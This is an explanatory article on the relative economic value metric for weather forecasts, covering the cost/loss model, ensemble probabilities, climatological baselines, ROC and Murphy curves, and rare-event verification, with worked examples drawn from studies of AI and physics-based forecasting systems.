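# Relative economic value for extreme-weather warnings: how the metric works and how to read it against climatology

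## Extreme-weather warnings and the decision to protect

Relative economic value (REV) measures how much a user saves by acting on a weather forecast instead of on long-run weather statistics alone, as a fraction of what a perfect forecast would have saved. A perfect forecast scores 1. A score of 0 means the user would have done equally well without the forecast, and a negative score means the user would have done better to ignore it.

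Meteorologists need a score of this kind because an accurate forecast may not be useful. The Centre for Australian Weather and Climate Research (CAWCR) gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right but of little use to anyone. Recent comparisons of AI forecast systems with physics-based ones also use REV, often for extremes. In *GenCast*, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) compared an AI system of the same name, built at Google DeepMind, with ENS, the physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They found that GenCast had 1.9 times the REV of ENS for next-day heat above the 99.99th percentile and a user with a cost/loss ratio of 0.05. To interpret that figure, the reader needs to understand the percentile, the cost/loss ratio and the probability on which the user acts.

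### From fifty forecasts to one probability

Nobody knows the present state of the atmosphere exactly, and small errors at the start of a forecast grow. Forecasting centres therefore run many forecasts for the same time, called an ensemble, with slightly different starting data for each forecast, or member. According to ECMWF's *Medium Range Ensemble*, its ENS ensemble has 50 perturbed members and one unperturbed control run, uses a grid of about 9 km, and forecasts up to 15 days ahead. AI systems produce ensembles too. GenCast generates each 12-hour step from random noise, so running it again with new noise produces another member. Price and colleagues generated 50 members to match ENS. ECMWF's own AI ensemble, described in *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, also has 50 perturbed members.

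Turning an ensemble into a probability is a matter of counting. If m of the K members predict the event, the probability is

p = m / K.

If 17 of 50 ensemble members predict at least 2 mm of rain in 12 hours, the forecast probability of that much rain is 17/50, or 34%.

A 50-member ensemble gives probabilities in steps of two percentage points, but an event that no member forecasts can still happen. ECMWF's *Consideration of Probability* suggests that a forecaster might assign 1–2% when no member has the event and 98–99% when all of them do. The difference between 0 and 1% hardly matters for everyday rain, but it can matter a good deal to someone guarding against a rare disaster.

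A probability also applies to a particular place and period. In ECMWF's example, the chance of heavy rain can be 70% somewhere in Belgium but 10% at Brussels Airport. Tests of forecast systems mostly use narrowly defined events, like rain at the airport. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which tests a system of the same name for forecasting extreme rain up to six hours ahead, treats each grid cell at each issue time as a separate case in which the event either happens or does not.

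The share of ensemble members that predict an event may not equal its real chance. Forecasters call probabilities reliable when events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, events given 30% about 30% of the time, and so on. Raw ensemble probabilities are often unreliable. ECMWF warns that low ones tend to be too low and high ones too high. Forecasters usually correct this through calibration, in which they compare past probabilities with how often the event happened and adjust new ones to match.

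### What counts as an event

Extreme heat has to be defined by an event threshold before it can be counted. The threshold is the weather value above which the event is considered to have happened. It can be a round number, such as 20 mm of rain in a day, or a percentile of the local record. The 99th percentile of temperature at a place is the value that 99% of the temperatures in its record do not exceed. A percentile threshold identifies heat that is unusual for that place, so it is higher in Dubai than in Helsinki.

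A percentile can be converted into a return period, the average time between exceedances at one place, if the number of values per day is known. One value in 10,000 exceeds the 99.99th percentile. With one value every six hours, 10,000 values span 2,500 days, or about 6.85 years, so Price and colleagues call an exceedance a "7-year high".

| Event threshold | Share of values above it | Average gap between exceedances, six-hourly values |
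|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 1 in 10 | 2.5 days |
| 99th percentile | 1 in 100 | 25 days |
| 99.9th percentile | 1 in 1,000 | 250 days |
| 99.99th percentile | 1 in 10,000 | 6.85 years |

These rows describe very different kinds of weather, although papers may refer to several of them as extremes. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports REV for values above the local 90th percentile and below the 10th, which occur many times a year in any town. Converting a percentile to a return period also depends on how often values are sampled. With one value a day instead of four, the 99.99th percentile has a return period of about 27 years. The return period is also an average, and hot afternoons tend to come in runs. With four values a day, if a typical heatwave brings three exceedances of the 99.99th percentile, these heatwaves occur about 20 years apart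 on average.

Checking whether an event happened requires a record of past weather, but most places on the globe have no thermometer. Researchers therefore often use an analysis, which is a gridded estimate of the weather at one moment that combines observations with a short model forecast. A reanalysis applies one fixed version of that procedure to decades of old observations, so that changes in method are not mistaken for changes in the weather. ERA5 is the reanalysis most used to train and test AI weather systems. GenCast, for example, was trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2018.

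An analysis is an estimate, so two analyses of the same afternoon can differ. Price and colleagues scored GenCast against ERA5 and ENS against ECMWF's operational analysis because they thought each system should be compared with its corresponding analysis. They also excluded rainfall from their main results because they lacked confidence in ERA5's precipitation data.

### Warnings and outcomes

To act on a probability such as 34%, the user needs a second threshold, the decision threshold, which is the forecast probability above which he or she protects. Writers often call both this and the event threshold, an amount of weather in degrees or millimetres, simply "the threshold". *MW-Nowcast* gives them separate symbols, ρ for the rain rate and γ for the probability. The phrase "threshold for action" can add to the confusion because, as ECMWF's *Basic ensemble Products* points out, the event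 threshold may itself be the point at which a user has to act. For example, a city might consider 38°C dangerous (event threshold) and open cooling centres whenever the chance of 38°C is above 10% (decision threshold).

With both thresholds fixed, every occasion falls into one of four boxes. The counts below are invented, for 1,000 occasions.

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
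| **Warning** | 14 hits | 36 false alarms |
| **No warning** | 6 misses | 944 correct negatives |

The event threshold determines which column an occasion falls in (event or no event), and the decision threshold determines which row (warning or no warning). If the city lowers its decision threshold from 10% to 5%, it will issue more warnings, usually with more hits and more false alarms, but there will still be 20 events. If it raises the event threshold from 38°C to 40°C, it will have a different forecasting problem, with fewer than 20 events.

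In the table, the base rate, s, is the share of all occasions on which the event happens (20 in 1,000, or 0.02). The hit rate, H, is the share of events that followed a warning (14 of 20, or 0.7). The false alarm rate, F, is the share of non-events with a warning (36 of 980, or about 0.04). Although F is small, 36 of the 50 warnings were false, because when events are rare, even a small fraction of the non-events can outnumber the hits.

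### When protecting pays

Whether 36 false alarms are too many depends on the costs of a false alarm and a miss. The cost-loss model reduces these to two numbers, C and L. Protecting costs C whether or not the event occurs. Failing to protect costs L if the event occurs and nothing otherwise.

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| **User protects** | C | C |
| **User does not protect** | L | 0 |

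Take all the occasions on which the probability of the event is p. Protecting costs C every time. Not protecting costs L on a fraction p of them and nothing on the rest, an average of pL. Protecting is therefore cheaper when

pL > C, that is, when p > C/L.

The user's best decision threshold is therefore the cost/loss ratio, C/L. When p equals C/L, protecting and not protecting have the same expected cost. If C is larger than L, protecting is never worthwhile.

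If C is 5 and L is 100, C/L is 0.05, the ratio in the GenCast heat example. When two of 50 members have the event, p is 4%. Over 100 such occasions, protecting costs 500 and not protecting costs 400, from four losses, so the user should take the risk. When three members have it, p is 6%. Protecting still costs 500, but not protecting costs 600, so one more member changes the right decision. At 6%, the user will protect needlessly on 94 occasions in 100 but still spend less overall, which is why CAWCR says that deliberately overforecasting a rare event may be justified when a miss is costly.

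A second user with C = 50 and L = 100 should protect only when at least 26 members have the event. Given the 34% forecast from earlier, the first user is right to protect and the second is right not to.

This is the practical case for issuing probabilities. Thompson (1972), in *The Potential Economic Benefits of Improvements in Weather Forecasting*, a report for NASA, noted that US forecasters then gave probabilities only for precipitation, and only at a limited number of places. Otherwise they issued categorical (yes-or-no) forecasts, which Thompson assumed named the more likely outcome. Such a forecast has a decision threshold of 50%. When the probability is 40%, the forecast is "no event", and the user with C = 5 and L = 100 goes unprotected, saving a cost of 5 but facing an average loss of 40.

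The model is older than that report. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces it to a 1922 paper by Ångström, while Price and colleagues credit Thompson's 1952 article on the operational deficiencies of categorical forecasts. In 1977, Murphy used the model to compare climatological, categorical, probabilistic and perfect forecasts. He showed that completely reliable probabilities are worth more than either categorical forecasts or climatology at every cost/loss ratio. Unreliable probabilities can be worth less than these alternatives for some users, but in the cases he examined, moderately unreliable ones were usually still worth more.

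Reliability matters because the rule treats p as the true probability of the event. If events that an ensemble gives a 4% chance happen 8% of the time, the user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.05 will not protect against them and will lose more on average than by protecting. Calibrating the forecasts or lowering the decision threshold would fix this.

The model also simplifies real life by assuming that protection averts the whole loss and that cost and loss fit on one scale. The scale need not be money. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, include human suffering in the loss from a disaster, provided that someone is willing to put a number on it. The model also assumes that the user cares only about average expense over many occasions, which is harder to defend, at least for disasters. Thompson thought that a business with limited capital would also want to avoid a run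 of losses that could ruin it, and so might reasonably depart from the strict rule.

### Two meanings of climatology

A climatology is a statistical description of a place's weather over many years, such as its averages, spread and percentiles, often given separately for each part of the year. According to its *Forecaster User Guide*, ECMWF builds its model climates from 20 or 30 years of analyses and re-forecasts (forecasts for past dates). Percentile thresholds come from a climatology. It can also supply a rudimentary forecast, since someone who knows nothing about tomorrow can still use an event's long-run frequency as its probability.

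In the literature on REV, "climatology" usually means the cheaper of two fixed policies, always protecting or never protecting, for a user who knows the base rate s but has no forecast. Always protecting costs C per occasion and never protecting costs sL on average, so the user should always protect if s is greater than C/L and otherwise never protect. This is the earlier rule with the base rate in place of the forecast probability.

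The climatological policy depends on the user as well as the weather. In the invented table, s is 0.02. For the user with C = 5 and L = 100, never protecting costs 2,000 over the 1,000 occasions and always protecting costs 5,000, so the policy is never to protect. For a neighbour with C = 1 and the same L, always protecting costs only 1,000, so the policy is to protect every time. For an event at the 99.99th percentile, s is 0.0001, and only a user whose loss is more than 10,000 times the cost of protection would always protect.

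This climatological policy has an REV of zero. The first user, acting on the warnings in the table, pays 5 for each of 50 warnings and 100 for each of six misses, a total of 850. Climatology would have cost that user 2,000. A perfect forecast would have cost 100, because the user would still have to protect against 20 events. The warnings save 1,150 of a possible 1,900, which gives an REV of about 0.61.

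## How a relative economic value curve is built

The REV of 0.61 came from comparing the expenses of acting on the warnings, following the climatological policy and acting on a perfect forecast. Repeating that calculation for every cost/loss ratio between 0 and 1 gives the REV curve. Richardson derives the curve from the average expense per occasion.

### Three expenses and one ratio

Someone who acts on warnings pays C for every warning, right or wrong, and L for every miss. Hits make up a share sH of all occasions, false alarms a share (1 − s)F and misses a share s(1 − H). The average expense is

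E_forecast = C[sH + (1 − s)F] + Ls(1 − H).

Someone who knows only the base rate pays C every time or L on a share s of occasions, whichever is less:

E_clim = min(C, sL).

Someone with a perfect forecast protects only when the event is coming:

E_perfect = sC.

REV is the saving from the forecast divided by the largest saving that any forecast could bring:

REV = (E_clim − E_forecast) / (E_clim − E_perfect).

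When all three expenses are divided by L, C and L appear only as the ratio C/L, which Richardson writes as α. A market stall that spends £5 to avoid losing £100 has the same α as a port that spends £50,000 to avoid losing £1 million. If they act on the same warnings, they therefore have the same REV, even though the port saves 10,000 times as much money.

The ratio is also enough when protection averts only part of the loss. *Relative Economic Value (REV)*, a documentation page for the open-source forecast-checking package scores, uses L1 for the avoidable part. All three users bear the unavoidable part whenever the event happens, so it cancels when one user's expense is subtracted from another's. The formula stays the same, except that C/L1 replaces C/L.

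The climatological policy switches from always protecting to never protecting when C/L passes the base rate, so the formula has two versions. If α is above s, never protecting is cheaper and E_clim is sL. After division by L, the saving from the forecast is sH(1 − α) − α(1 − s)F and the largest possible saving is s(1 − α), which gives

REV = H − F × [(1 − s)/s] × [α/(1 − α)].

This user would otherwise never protect, so hits bring the gains and false alarms reduce them. If α is below s, always protecting is cheaper and E_clim is C. The saving from the forecast is then α(1 − s)(1 − F) − s(1 − H)(1 − α), the largest possible saving is α(1 − s), and

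REV = (1 − F) − (1 − H) × [s/(1 − s)] × [(1 − α)/α].

Without warnings, this user would always protect. The gains come from correct negatives, when the user can safely skip the expense of protection, and misses reduce those gains.

### The peak and the two crossing points

The two formulas fix the shape of the curve for any one decision threshold. While α is below s, the factor (1 − α)/α shrinks as α grows, so misses weigh less and REV rises. Once α is above s, the factor α/(1 − α) grows, so false alarms weigh more and REV falls. The peak is at C/L = s. There the bracketed factors cancel, and both formulas give

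maximum REV = H − F.

Meteorologists call H − F the Peirce or Kuipers skill score. At C/L = s, always protecting and never protecting cost the same, so climatology gives no basis for choosing between them and a forecast can help most. Forecasts of different events can have equally high peaks, but each peak is at the base rate of its own event.

To find where REV is positive, it helps to compare the forecast with each fixed policy separately. A user who follows the warnings differs from one who never protects only on the warned occasions. Protecting on these costs C each time. Not protecting costs L multiplied by the share of warnings that come true. Following the warnings is cheaper than never protecting only if

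C/L < sH / [sH + (1 − s)F],

where the right-hand side is the share of warnings that come true.

A user who follows the warnings differs from one who always protects only on the unwarned occasions. Going unprotected then saves C each time but costs L multiplied by the share of unwarned occasions on which the event strikes. Following the warnings is cheaper than always protecting only if

C/L > s(1 − H) / [s(1 − H) + (1 − s)(1 − F)],

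where the right-hand side is that share. Climatology is the cheaper of the two policies, so REV is positive only when C/L lies between these limits. The distance between them is another established measure, the Clayton skill score. If H equals F, the event is as likely after a warning as after none, both limits equal s, and the forecast has value for nobody.

### One thousand days and two decision thresholds

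Suppose an ensemble forecasts an event that happens on 50 days in 1,000, so s = 0.05. One user takes protective action at a low forecast probability, and another waits for a high one.

| | Low decision threshold | High decision threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 40 | 20 |
| False alarms | 110 | 10 |
| Misses | 10 | 30 |
| Correct negatives | 840 | 940 |
| Hit rate, H | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| False alarm rate, F | 0.116 | 0.011 |
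| Share of warnings that come true | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Share of unwarned days with the event | 0.012 | 0.031 |

Let L be 100 and C be 10, so that C/L is 0.1. Over the 1,000 days, never protecting costs 5,000 and always protecting costs 10,000, so climatology costs the lower of the two, 5,000. A perfect forecast costs 500. With the low threshold, the user pays 2,500 for 150 warnings and 10 misses. This saves 2,500 of a possible 4,500 relative to climatology, which gives an REV of 0.56. With the high threshold, 30 warnings and 30 misses cost 3,300, and REV is 0.38. The low threshold is better despite its 110 false alarms, because each false alarm costs 10 and each extra hit saves 90.

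With the same forecasts and weather but C = 40, climatology still costs 5,000, while a perfect forecast now costs 2,000. The low threshold costs 7,000, which is more than never protecting, so its REV is −0.67. The high threshold costs 4,200, for an REV of 0.27.

| C/L | REV, low threshold | REV, high threshold | Better of these two and the fixed policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.16 | −2.14 | 0 (always protect) |
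| 0.02 | 0.37 | −0.56 | 0.37 |
| 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| 0.4 | −0.67 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | −8.00 | −0.40 | 0 (never protect) |

Both curves peak at a cost/loss ratio of 0.05, which equals the base rate. REV is positive for ratios from 0.012 to 0.27 with the low threshold and from 0.031 to 0.67 with the high one. These ranges follow from the shares in the first table. REV cannot exceed 1, but it has no lower limit. It is −8 for the low threshold at a ratio of 0.8 because a perfect forecast would save a user only 1,000, while acting on the low threshold loses 8,000.

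### Potential REV

A user with access to the probabilities can choose either threshold. The two cost the same when 150C + 10L = 30C + 30L, which happens at C/L = 1/6. This is because the low threshold adds 120 warnings to those of the high one, and 20 of these, or one in six, are correct. Protecting on those extra days saves money only if the user's cost/loss ratio is below 1/6.

The last column of the table gives the upper envelope of the curves, which is the highest REV available at each cost/loss ratio (C/L). The envelope is zero up to C/L = 0.012, where always protecting is best. It then rises steeply along the low-threshold curve to an REV of 0.68 at the base rate and falls along the same curve to 0.36 at C/L = 1/6. From there it follows the high-threshold curve, which slopes more gently, to zero at C/L = 0.67. Above that ratio, the best policy is never to protect. A 50-member ensemble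 provides many more thresholds than the two used here, so its envelope has many more pieces and a smoother outline.

The height of this envelope is potential REV, the highest REV reached when the best decision threshold is chosen afterwards for each cost/loss ratio. Price and colleagues place their thresholds halfway between the probabilities that an ensemble can produce, which for 50 members gives 1%, 3%, 5% and so on up to 99%. They add a threshold below 0%, which every forecast exceeds, so the user always protects, and one above 100%, which no forecast exceeds, so the user never protects. One of these two strategies always matches climatology, so potential REV cannot fall below 0.

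This lower limit makes the curve easier to read but hides harm. At C/L = 0.01, the high threshold would leave a user much worse off than climatology, yet potential REV is 0 because it is calculated as if the user knew to ignore the forecast. Price and colleagues define potential REV separately, then shorten the name to "REV". *MW-Nowcast* likewise gives the maximum over all attainable probability thresholds. It notes that negative values mean a worse result than climatology, but this maximum can be negative only if the options omit one of the two fixed policies.

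### Taking the stated probability at face value

Potential REV assumes the user has already found the best decision threshold. A user with no record of past forecasts would more naturally act whenever the issued probability p exceeds C/L. Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs (2015), in *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value*, call this taking the forecast at face value. This is the best policy if the forecasts are reliable. Otherwise, the best threshold is the issued probability at which the event actually occurs with frequency C/L.

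An example in the scores documentation shows the difference between face-value and potential REV. It uses made-up forecast probabilities for 77 winter nights, 33 of which had frost. A road manager with C/L = 0.3 who grits whenever the stated chance of frost is at least 30% gets a face-value REV of 0.51. The potential REV is 0.65, which the manager can reach by also gritting on the seven nights with a stated chance of 25%. Frost came on four of those seven nights, or about 57%, well above the manager's cost/loss ratio. For a manager with C/L = 0.1, the face-value and potential REVs are both 0.43.

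A badly chosen threshold can remove all the value. In *Obtaining economic value from the EPS*, Richardson examined six-day forecasts for Europe in January and February 1998 from ECMWF's Ensemble Prediction System (EPS), now called ENS. The event was a temperature more than 4°C above normal at the 850 hPa level, about 1.5 km up. A user with C/L = 0.1 obtained 40% of the possible saving by acting when the probability was 10% or more, and nothing by waiting until it was above 50%.

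Poor calibration affects face-value REV but, with enough data, hardly affects potential REV. Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2023) illustrate this with a synthetic experiment in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*. They drew true event probabilities between 0 and 0.5, averaging 1/8, and compared four forecasters. The first issued the true probability, the second halved it, the third doubled it, and the fourth added random noise. Halving or doubling every probability keeps the forecasts in the same order, so the second and third forecasters can produce the same warnings as the first by using a different threshold. All three therefore have the same potential REV. The noisy forecaster has lost information that no change of threshold can restore. Yet for users who act at a stated probability of about 20%, the noisy forecasts did better than the halved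 and doubled ones.

Potential REV would therefore rank the halved forecasts above the noisy ones, but a user with C/L = 0.2 who takes probabilities at face value would be better off with the noisy ones. Price and colleagues chose potential REV because ensembles are rarely perfectly calibrated and they wanted to know what a system could offer after optimal recalibration. That makes sense for a forecasting centre, which can correct its probabilities before issuing them. Face-value REV is the better guide for someone who will use the raw output.

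Papers that report REV may choose the decision threshold differently. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026), which presents a lightweight AI forecasting system, says it follows the calculation of Price and colleagues, but it describes using each cost/loss ratio as the decision threshold, which gives face-value REV. Its comparison with operational ensembles therefore penalizes any poor calibration, and its figures are not directly comparable with GenCast's.

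Choosing the threshold afterwards also relies on the same outcomes used to test the forecast, which can overstate a system's value when events are few. To estimate what users would gain in practice, one can calibrate the forecasts on earlier years, then assume that users in a later year act whenever the corrected probability exceeds their cost-loss ratio.

### Ensembles against single forecasts

A single forecast either predicts the event or does not, so it gives one set of warnings and one REV curve. An ensemble gives a curve for each decision threshold. Much of the early work on REV examined how much value being able to choose the threshold added.

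Richardson evaluated five-day forecasts of more than 1 mm of rain in 24 hours for the northern hemisphere outside the tropics in the winter of 2001–02. The single control forecast's REV peaked at about 0.4, near C/L = 0.3, and the forecast had no value for users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. The ensemble's potential REV was higher for all users and was positive over a much wider range of ratios. No fixed probability threshold could have achieved this, because acting at 20% suited users with low cost/loss ratios and acting at 80% suited those with high ones.

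Richardson (2000), in *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF ensemble prediction system*, compared an ensemble with a single forecast from the same model. The ensemble's probabilities were more valuable to users than the single forecast, and for many users this held even when the single forecast had a shorter lead time. He estimated that the ensemble's information about uncertainty benefited users as much as many years of model development would. He also found that 50 members were substantially better than 10 for a range of users, although their standard skill scores differed only slightly.

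These comparisons do not count the computing needed to run an ensemble, which is far more than one forecast needs on the same grid. *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, from the US weather agency NOAA, compares a single forecast on a fine grid with a 14-member ensemble on a coarser one, so that both use comparable computing resources. It summarises work of the kind that Zhu and colleagues published in 2002. The events were based on the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, about 5.5 km up, which the researchers divided into ten ranges equally likely in the long run.

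One day ahead, most users gained more from the ensemble, but those with cost/loss ratios between 0.2 and 0.5 gained more from the finer single forecast. At three days and beyond, the ensemble was better for every user. This fits the way forecast errors grow, because there is little uncertainty for an ensemble to describe on the first day, so extra detail can be worth more than knowing how far to trust the forecast, but by the third day it is worth less.

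Comparing the ensemble with a single forecast may still be unfair, because statisticians can turn the single forecast into probabilities by studying its past errors. NOAA argues that this conversion would not help users whose cost/loss ratio equals the share of the control's warnings that come true, and that these users also do better with the ensemble. This is a weak test, since a yes/no forecast has an REV of zero at that ratio. ECMWF tested the objection more directly by "dressing" its high-resolution single forecast with a spread of possible errors. This raised the forecast's value, but the ensemble was still better in the medium range. So the ensemble's advantage comes partly from offering a choice of thresholds, which dressing can also do, and partly from showing which days are harder to predict.

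The pattern has held as forecasts have improved. Richardson, in *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, found it again in seven-day temperature forecasts for the winter of 2021–22, with 50 members against one control run. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* reports an AI example. The study added random variation at two stages of Aardvark Weather, an AI system that makes a single forecast directly from raw observations, to produce 49 members. It compared maximum REV for values above the local 90th percentile and below the 10th. Ten days ahead, the single forecast's maximum was 0.07 and the ensemble's was 0.32, averaged over several weather variables. Having probabilities accounts for only part of the gain, because the extra training also reduced the error of the average forecast by 11% over all variables and lead times.

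### The ROC curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a standard way of testing probability forecasts, uses the same information as potential REV except for the base rate and the cost/loss ratio. It plots the hit rate H against the false alarm rate F, with one point for each decision threshold. Never protecting gives the point (0, 0), and always protecting gives (1, 1). Warnings that carry no information lie on the diagonal between them, where H = F. A point's height above this diagonal is H − F, which equals the peak value of the REV curve for that threshold.

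The best point on the ROC curve depends on the user. Whichever fixed policy climatology favours, the cheapest decision threshold is the one with the largest value of

H − kF, where k = [(1 − s)/s] × [α/(1 − α)].

In the 1,000-day example, k is 2.1 for a user with C/L = 0.1. An extra percentage point of false alarm rate is worthwhile for this user only if it adds at least 2.1 points of hit rate, and the low threshold has the higher value. At C/L = 0.4, k is 12.7 and the high threshold has the higher value. Points close together on a ROC plot can have quite different values for a user with a large k. Richardson found that in the 1998 forecasts, the control's points were close to the ensemble's ROC curve, yet the ensemble's additional value could be substantial.

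The ROC curve depends on the order of the forecast probabilities, not their values. If a forecaster doubles every probability without changing their order, each point on the curve corresponds to a new probability threshold but doesn't move. Wilks (2001) showed in *A skill score based on economic value for probability forecasts* that this makes the ROC curve insensitive to bias, so it measures potential skill instead of actual skill. Potential REV has the same limitation, so a good ROC curve and a high potential REV are not independent evidence that users can act on the stated probabilities.

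### Murphy curves and the Brier score

Face-value REV is closely connected to a different kind of plot. Instead of measuring savings against climatology, one can measure waste against a perfect forecast. A false alarm wastes C. A miss wastes L − C, because a perfect forecast would still have required the user to pay for protection. With L set to 1, the average waste is

α × (share of false alarms) + (1 − α) × (share of misses).

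Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, introduced the name Murphy diagram for a plot of this quantity against α when each user acts at face value. Lower is better. For users who take the forecast at face value,

REV = 1 − (waste with the forecast) / (waste with climatology),

so an REV curve and a Murphy curve contain the same information once the base rate is known. In the 1,000-day example, suppose that the low decision threshold is the user's own C/L of 0.1. The waste over 1,000 days is then 0.1 × 110 + 0.9 × 10 = 20, against 45 for climatology, and 1 − 20/45 gives the REV of 0.56 again.

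The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. It can be derived by adding up the waste of users spread evenly over all cost/loss ratios α from 0 to 1. If the event does not happen, users with α below p have protected unnecessarily, and each has wasted α. Adding this up from 0 to p gives p²/2. If the event does happen, users with α above p are unprotected and each has wasted 1 − α, which adds up to (1 − p)²/2. Either way, the total is half of (p − y)², so averaging over forecasts gives half the Brier score. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, double the waste at each ratio so that the area under their Murphy curve equals the Brier score.

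The Brier skill score puts a forecast's Brier score on a scale where climatology scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1. If users' C/L values are evenly spread, and all users have the same L and take the probabilities at face value, the skill score therefore equals their total saving divided by the total that perfect forecasts would save them. This is a weighted average of face-value REV, in which users with C/L near the base rate count for more because they have more to save.

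Assuming that users' cost/loss ratios are evenly spread can give a misleading picture of forecasts for a rare event. In Richardson's example of five-day forecasts of more than 20 mm of rain in a day, the base rate was 0.02. The Brier skill score was only 0.06, but potential REV reached about 0.6 for users with low cost/loss ratios, and a skill score based on the area under the ROC curve was 0.65. With even spreading and this base rate, users with ratios above 0.1 account for 83% of the total that perfect forecasts could save, so the Brier skill score mostly reflects users for whom the forecasts had little value. Richardson suggests treating the Brier and ROC skill scores as rough lower and upper bounds on value, because real users seem to have low cost/loss ratios more often than high ones.

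The Brier score is a proper score, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Loveday and colleagues explain that, apart from technical exceptions, every proper score is a weighted average of the points on a Murphy curve. The Brier score weights all cost/loss ratios equally. The logarithmic score, also common, puts much more weight on ratios near 0 and 1, and it gives an infinite penalty when an event happens after a forecast of 0%. A raw ensemble gets that penalty the first time an event occurs that none of its members predicted.

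If one system's Murphy curve is below another's everywhere, the system with the lower curve is better for every user in the cost-loss model and under every proper score. If the curves cross, two proper scores can rank the systems in opposite orders. Dimitriadis and colleagues proved that when both systems are perfectly calibrated, their ROC curves cross as many times as their Murphy curves. Without calibration, one system may look clearly better on the ROC curves even though some users would do better with the other.

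The whole curve can show that a change to a forecast helps some users and harms others. Loveday and colleagues compared automated thunderstorm probabilities for the tropical waters north of Australia with the official ones, which meteorologists had edited. The meteorologists often lowered probabilities to just under 30% to match a separate outlook in which "possible" meant less than 30%. For next-day forecasts, the edits helped many users or left them no worse off, but the official forecasts were worse than the automated ones for users with decision thresholds between 22% and 29%. Loveday and colleagues attribute the worst result, at a threshold of 28%, to this capping, which improved the forecasts for users with thresholds of 30% or more but degraded them for users with thresholds just below that.

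### One number for many users

Forecasting centres often want a single score. Wilks considered averaging the REV curve to get one and found that the result can depend very strongly on the assumed mix of cost/loss ratios among users. If the two sets of warnings in the 1,000-day example came from rival yes/no systems, changing this mix could reverse their ranking. When 90% of users have C/L = 0.1 and the rest have 0.4, the system with many warnings has an average REV of 0.43, against 0.37 for the cautious one. When users are split equally between the two ratios, the averages are −0.06 and 0.32.

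The assumed mix of users can also affect the choice of ensemble size. For users spread evenly over all cost/loss ratios, Richardson found little to gain from more than about 30 to 50 ensemble members. When he gave more weight to users with low cost/loss ratios and considered an event with a base rate of 0.01, he found potential benefits from ensembles of several hundred members. A centre that judged ensemble size by the Brier skill score alone could conclude that 50 members were enough, even though users guarding against rare and very costly events would still benefit from more.

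## What the formula says when the event is very rare

At the 99.99th percentile the base rate is 0.0001, and few known users have a cost/loss ratio close to that. Richardson lists ratios from studies of real decisions: 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. Price and colleagues consider 0.01 to 0.2 typical of severe weather. Even 0.01 is a hundred times the base rate, so the climatological policy for nearly all users is never to protect. Separate base rates for each season or place change this only if one of them exceeds the user's cost/loss ratio.

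### Hits minus weighted false alarms

The earlier formula for C/L above s becomes simpler with b, the number of false alarms per event, which equals F × (1 − s)/s:

REV = H − b × (C/L) / (1 − C/L).

This form is exact. Each hit saves the user L − C, and each false alarm costs the user C. Correct negatives do not appear in the formula because the user pays nothing in those cases, with or without the forecast.

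Suppose a system has a hit rate of 0.6 and gives four false alarms per event. With s = 0.0001, a million occasions include 100 events, and the system produces 60 hits, 40 misses, 400 false alarms and 999,500 correct negatives.

| C/L | Weight on each false alarm per event | Deduction for four | REV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
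| 0.13 | 0.150 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.250 | 1.00 | −0.40 |

REV reaches zero at C/L = 0.13 because 60 of the 460 warnings, or 13%, come true.

The false alarm rate F in this example is only 0.0004, but with 9,999 non-events for every event, it still produces four false alarms per event. Raising F by just 0.001 would add ten more and, for a user with C/L = 0.05, reduce REV by 0.53. For very rare events, b is therefore much easier to interpret than F.

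Medical researchers use almost the same formula. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives the "net benefit" of a diagnostic model as the share of patients who are true positives, minus p/(1 − p) times the share who are false positives. Here p is the risk above which a doctor would treat. If missing a cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary procedure, p is 0.2. With p in place of C/L, net benefit is REV multiplied by the base rate.

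Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, object to several scores that leave out correct negatives, because these scores do not correct for lucky hits. The same score can then be better than chance in one set of forecasts and worse than chance in another. The REV formula also leaves out correct negatives here, but it avoids this problem because random warnings always score below zero when C/L is above s. With s = 0.0001, for example, warning at random on one occasion in 1,000 gives about ten false alarms per event and almost no hits, for an REV of −0.53 at C/L = 0.05.

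Ebert and Milne also describe three months of tornado predictions that Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published in 1884. Finley predicted 100 tornadoes, of which 28 occurred, and missed 23 others. About 96.6% of his predictions were correct, but a critic pointed out that always predicting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. For Finley's predictions, H is 0.55 and b is 1.41 in the rare-event formula, which gives an REV of 0.47 for a user with C/L = 0.05 and −0.86 for one with C/L = 0.5. Counting correct predictions treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which in the cost-loss model is true only at C/L = 0.5.

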